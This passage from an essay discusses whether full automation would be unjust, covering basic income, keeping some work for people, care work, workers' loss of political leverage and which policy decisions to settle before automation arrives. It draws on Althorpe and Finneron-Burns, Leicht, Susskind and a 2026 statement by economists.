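A government could guarantee everyone an income and leave them to find their own purposes. Some philosophers think it would owe them more, because justice also covers the benefits and burdens of work. *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, by Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, examines whether people would have a complaint if machines took over most work, including unpaid work such as cleaning their own homes.

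Althorpe and Finneron-Burns consider income, meaningfulness and three of the goods that Gheaus and Herzog list: excellence, community and social contribution. They argue that people could get all of these outside work, except social contribution, as long as the state provided something like a basic income.

Contribution is different because the paper defines work as activity that is useful or necessary to others. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns reject the idea that games could replace it. Taking a depressed friend golfing is useful to him, but society doesn't depend on it the way it depends on people raising children. Building houses as a hobby would be no better a substitute, since anyone who needed a house would get one from robots.

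Even so, they doubt that this loss would be unjust. People now have reason to value contributing because they depend on one another's work. If machines ended that dependence, insisting on contribution might impose one period's values on people living in a very different one. This reply is persuasive about people born into such a society. It is less persuasive about a nurse who loses her job at 50, and the paper sets the near future aside. The paper also assumes too quickly that people who are not needed will not mind. Parents whose children have left home often miss being needed, even though they know the children can manage.

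Liberals have a further reason to prefer income and free time. Many hold that the state should not rank ways of life, and Althorpe and Finneron-Burns point out that making these benefits available only through work would favour one way of life over others. The philosopher John Rawls once wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. Philippe Van Parijs replied in "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" (1991) that a state which supports only willing workers favours people who like to work, and he argued for paying everyone a basic income. Rawls's position assumed that plenty of work needed doing. Under full automation there would be none, so even Rawls would have little reason to deny the surfers support.

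But a basic income can't buy a job in which other people need you. Suppose 100 households on an island teach one another's children and repair one another's roofs. Each could save $1,000 a year by using machines instead. Every household that switches makes the islanders rely on one another a little less, which each household minds as much as losing $30. Switching looks sensible to each household because its own switch saves it $1,000 and loses it the equivalent of only $30. But once all 100 have switched, each has saved $1,000 and lost the equivalent of $3,000.

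The islanders could avoid this by agreeing to keep some of the work for themselves. No official would have to declare that roofing is a better life than surfing, because the rule would be based on what the islanders want. A society can therefore protect work and remain neutral, but neutrality also gives the few households who would rather have the $1,000 a fair claim to compensation.

Creating jobs just to keep people occupied is unlikely to help. The political theorist Jon Elster argued in 1988 that a right to work would defeat itself if its purpose were to give people self-respect, because people get self-respect from doing something that others value. Paying a clerk to file papers that a machine has already filed would give her an income and a timetable, but she would know that the filing was pointless. To offer people work that matters, a society would have to keep machines from doing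 some necessary work and accept the drawbacks.

While some work remains, governments can share it out more evenly. Fortune (2026) describes the economist Alex Tabarrok's point that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Cutting everyone's week from five days to three removes 40 per cent of working time, as does laying off 40 per cent of workers and leaving the rest on five days. But with the three-day week, everyone has a job and a long weekend. A society can prefer that option without deciding what makes life meaningful.

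Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think care work will certainly remain. They distinguish functional care, such as feeding and washing, from affective care, such as listening and loving. Robots may learn functional care, but the two are hard to separate, like the tasks in a strongly bundled job. A parent who bathes a baby also talks to her and looks her in the eye. Women do most of this work now. If machines took over everything else, men could end up with far more free time than women, so Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that justice would require sharing the burden of care equally.

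Like Knell and Rüther's hopes for caring jobs, this conclusion assumes that machines will not replace human carers. It also treats care as a burden, even though, according to the paper, care would be the main way left to contribute anything. Getting up four times a night for a baby is a burden, but someone with nobody to look after might still envy the parent. Fairness could then require giving more people the chance to care for somebody.

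### Changing first and answering later

Societies have usually changed how they work without first agreeing on what work is for. Amodei observes that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting and its rituals meaningless, and could not have imagined what people would do all day in an industrial economy. He concludes that societies tend to settle such questions over time, through many separate decisions.

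They do not always resolve themselves quickly. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and it employed children. Parliament did not ban children under nine from most textile mills until 1833. It acted without a theory of childhood, which supports Amodei, but by then two generations had grown up in the mills. If full automation harmed people in ways that took sixty years to put right, the eventual remedy would be little comfort to them.

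Cowen, an economist, expects the change to be slow enough for people to adapt. He thinks it will take less time than the 40 years the United States needed to distribute electricity properly, but far more than the year or two some people at AI companies imagine. In the meantime people will have to rebuild nearly every institution, from charities to political parties, and he predicts that this will leave them "drenched in meaning" and exhausted by it. He is less sure that they will do it well, citing Buffalo, New York, which has beautiful buildings from before 1940 and, in his view, horrible ones from after the war.

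This account is plausible for people who run charities and write books, but less convincing for a bookkeeper whose employer no longer needs her. Even if she is living in dramatic times, she can help rebuild the institutions only if someone asks her to, and they may not need many people. Cowen mentions a think tank that wanted to hire one person with AI agents to do the work of a whole staff.

Some answers may also be impossible to get in advance. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people find out which ways of life are good partly through "experiments in living". A worker may not know whether she would miss her job until she has been without it for a year. This is a good reason to try automating jobs in a few towns or occupations first, rather than across a whole country at once. A nationwide experiment would teach little, because there would be no one to compare with, and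 it would do a lot of damage if it failed.

Waiting would harm people too. More than 5,000 Americans die from injuries at work each year. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns cite research showing that in the United States, Black workers are 39 per cent and Hispanic workers 27 per cent more likely than white workers to be injured on the job, so automating dangerous work would also reduce an inequality. If society spent another twenty years reflecting, much of the harm would fall on workers such as miners and roofers rather than on any professors who wanted the delay.

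That harm is a reason to automate dangerous jobs first, not to automate everything. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns say that dangerous and dirty work is often the easiest to automate, but AI has so far advanced faster in mathematics and programming than in physical work. Slowing the automation of office jobs would do roofers little direct harm, unless the same AI would also have produced better robots or new medicines.

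### When nobody needs people's labour

People who know how they want to live without a job still need the means to do it. Workers can now defend their interests partly because the economy stops if they stop working. In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht asks what would happen to welfare and democracy if workers lost this leverage.

Leicht describes three possible answers. On what he calls the "thin veneer" view, people have rights and benefits only because they can threaten to strike or revolt, so they would lose those rights and benefits soon after the economy stopped needing them. On the "deep utopia" view, people want to look after one another and will do so once there is enough for everybody. Leicht attributes this view to Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI and argues that society should automate all jobs. Its main evidence is that societies have given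 more to welfare and charity as they have grown richer.

He prefers a "thick veneer" view in between, in which welfare would continue for years out of habit. But people now support welfare partly because they face similar risks and can imagine needing it themselves. The owners of an automated economy would not fear needing it. They might eventually wonder why they were paying for everyone else, and by then it would be too late for people to go on strike.

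Leicht doesn't think threatening to stop buying things would help either. If the government ended a person's benefits, the taxpayers who had funded them could spend the money themselves. He also doesn't think people would be safe if each of them owned some compute, because those with power could take it away. He doubts that people could count on support even if AI made it very cheap, since the United States cut its foreign aid although aid was a small part of its spending.

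Amodei has the same fear. He writes that democracy ultimately rests on the population being necessary for the economy to run, and that the social contract may stop working if that is no longer true.

Pensioners are a counterexample. Most of them do no paid work and can't strike, yet British governments have for years raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent. Pensioners have this power because they vote. But Leicht could answer that younger voters accept the expense because they expect to be old one day, while few owners of data centres expect to lose everything and live on a basic income.

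Countries with a lot of oil are another imperfect test, because their governments can get rich without taxing many workers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found its oil in 1969, and it saved much of the money in a public fund. Equatorial Guinea found oil in the 1990s under a dictator, who is still in power, and most of its people remained poor. Two countries prove little, but they fit Leicht's view that institutions can survive such a change if they are strong before the money arrives.

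Leicht wants automation to go no faster than societies can build institutions to handle it, and would slow it where necessary by keeping people in roles where they add something. He doesn't want to halt AI research, because he thinks a halt would be politically hopeless and would give up enormous benefits. He also considers full automation unlikely, but his argument applies to partial automation too, since workers would lose some leverage even if their share of the economy only shrank.

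### What to decide early

The case for settling something in advance depends on how hard it would be to change later. Suppose a country is considering replacing all its human teachers. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this would turn out well, with a benefit of 100. If it turned out badly and the country could never bring human teaching back, the loss would be 200. The expected value of going ahead is:

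0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

Alternatively, the country could let one region try it for ten years. Suppose the delay reduces the possible benefit from 100 to 80, the region's own losses are small enough to ignore, and the trial gives a clear answer. The country would then go ahead only if the answer was good, so the expected value would be 0.7 × 80, or 56, which is much better than going ahead at once. But if the country could easily rehire teachers, and so would lose only 30 from a mistake, the expected value of going ahead at once would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30, or 61, and it would do better not to wait. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a society should be more careful about mistakes it can't easily correct.

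In a lecture from April 2026, Susskind, in *A World Without Work*, separates four problems that people would face without work. They are how to share out income, how people can contribute to the common pot if not through jobs and taxes, where they find meaning, and what to do about the power of large technology companies. These problems differ a great deal in how well they can wait:

| Decision | How hard is it to change later? | When to make it |
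|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines, land and energy | Very hard, because owners can use their wealth to resist | Before ownership becomes concentrated |
| How people keep political power, including control over armed machines | Perhaps impossible for people who have already lost it | Before the economy stops needing them |
| How people without wages get an income | Governments can adjust the amount, but nobody can wait years for food and rent | Before wages fall |
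| Which jobs to keep for people | Fairly easy while trained people remain, hard once they have gone | Gradually, after trials |
| How to spend free time | Easy for each person | Whenever they like |

Owning assets is more secure than receiving an income from the government. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut it by half, to about $1,000 each, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve each year's payment. Alaskans could at least vote for politicians who promised to restore the full amount. If they had owned shares in the fund outright, the cut would have been harder to make, but a government that didn't answer to them could have seized the shares. Political power therefore matters most, because people need it to protect both their income and their property.

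Questions about meaning mostly belong at the bottom of the table, with the important exception that skills can disappear. If a country trained no nurses for 40 years, it could quickly repeal its laws on machine nursing but would have nobody left to train new nurses. Keeping some training going would preserve the choice at little cost. The same is true of the clubs and associations that Frey wants, because people can't start them quickly when they discover they need them. A government can support many kinds, from choirs to volunteer fire brigades, without deciding which gives life the most meaning.

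### What the economists asked for

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement on these problems. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints the statement and reports that it had almost 2,000 signatories within days.

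The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to work now to understand the economics of such AI and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it to complement people and benefit society.

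It names no particular tax, law or form of ownership, and Axios attributes the breadth of support to this vagueness. The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and said he was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Korinek gave a reason to act early in the organisers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He said societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Cochrane is right that a government can do harm by regulating what it doesn't understand, but his objection is stronger against directing the technology than against preparing a way to pay people who lose their wages.

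The statement never mentions meaning or purpose, but it does take a side on work, because AI that complements people makes their labour more valuable, while AI that replaces them does not. One signatory, the economist Daron Acemoglu, made the value judgement explicit when he described the pursuit of AGI as an agenda for "displacing humans from meaningful work". Someone who agrees with Danaher that people would live better without jobs could support the call for new institutions, but would want them to prepare for the end of work rather than try to prevent it.
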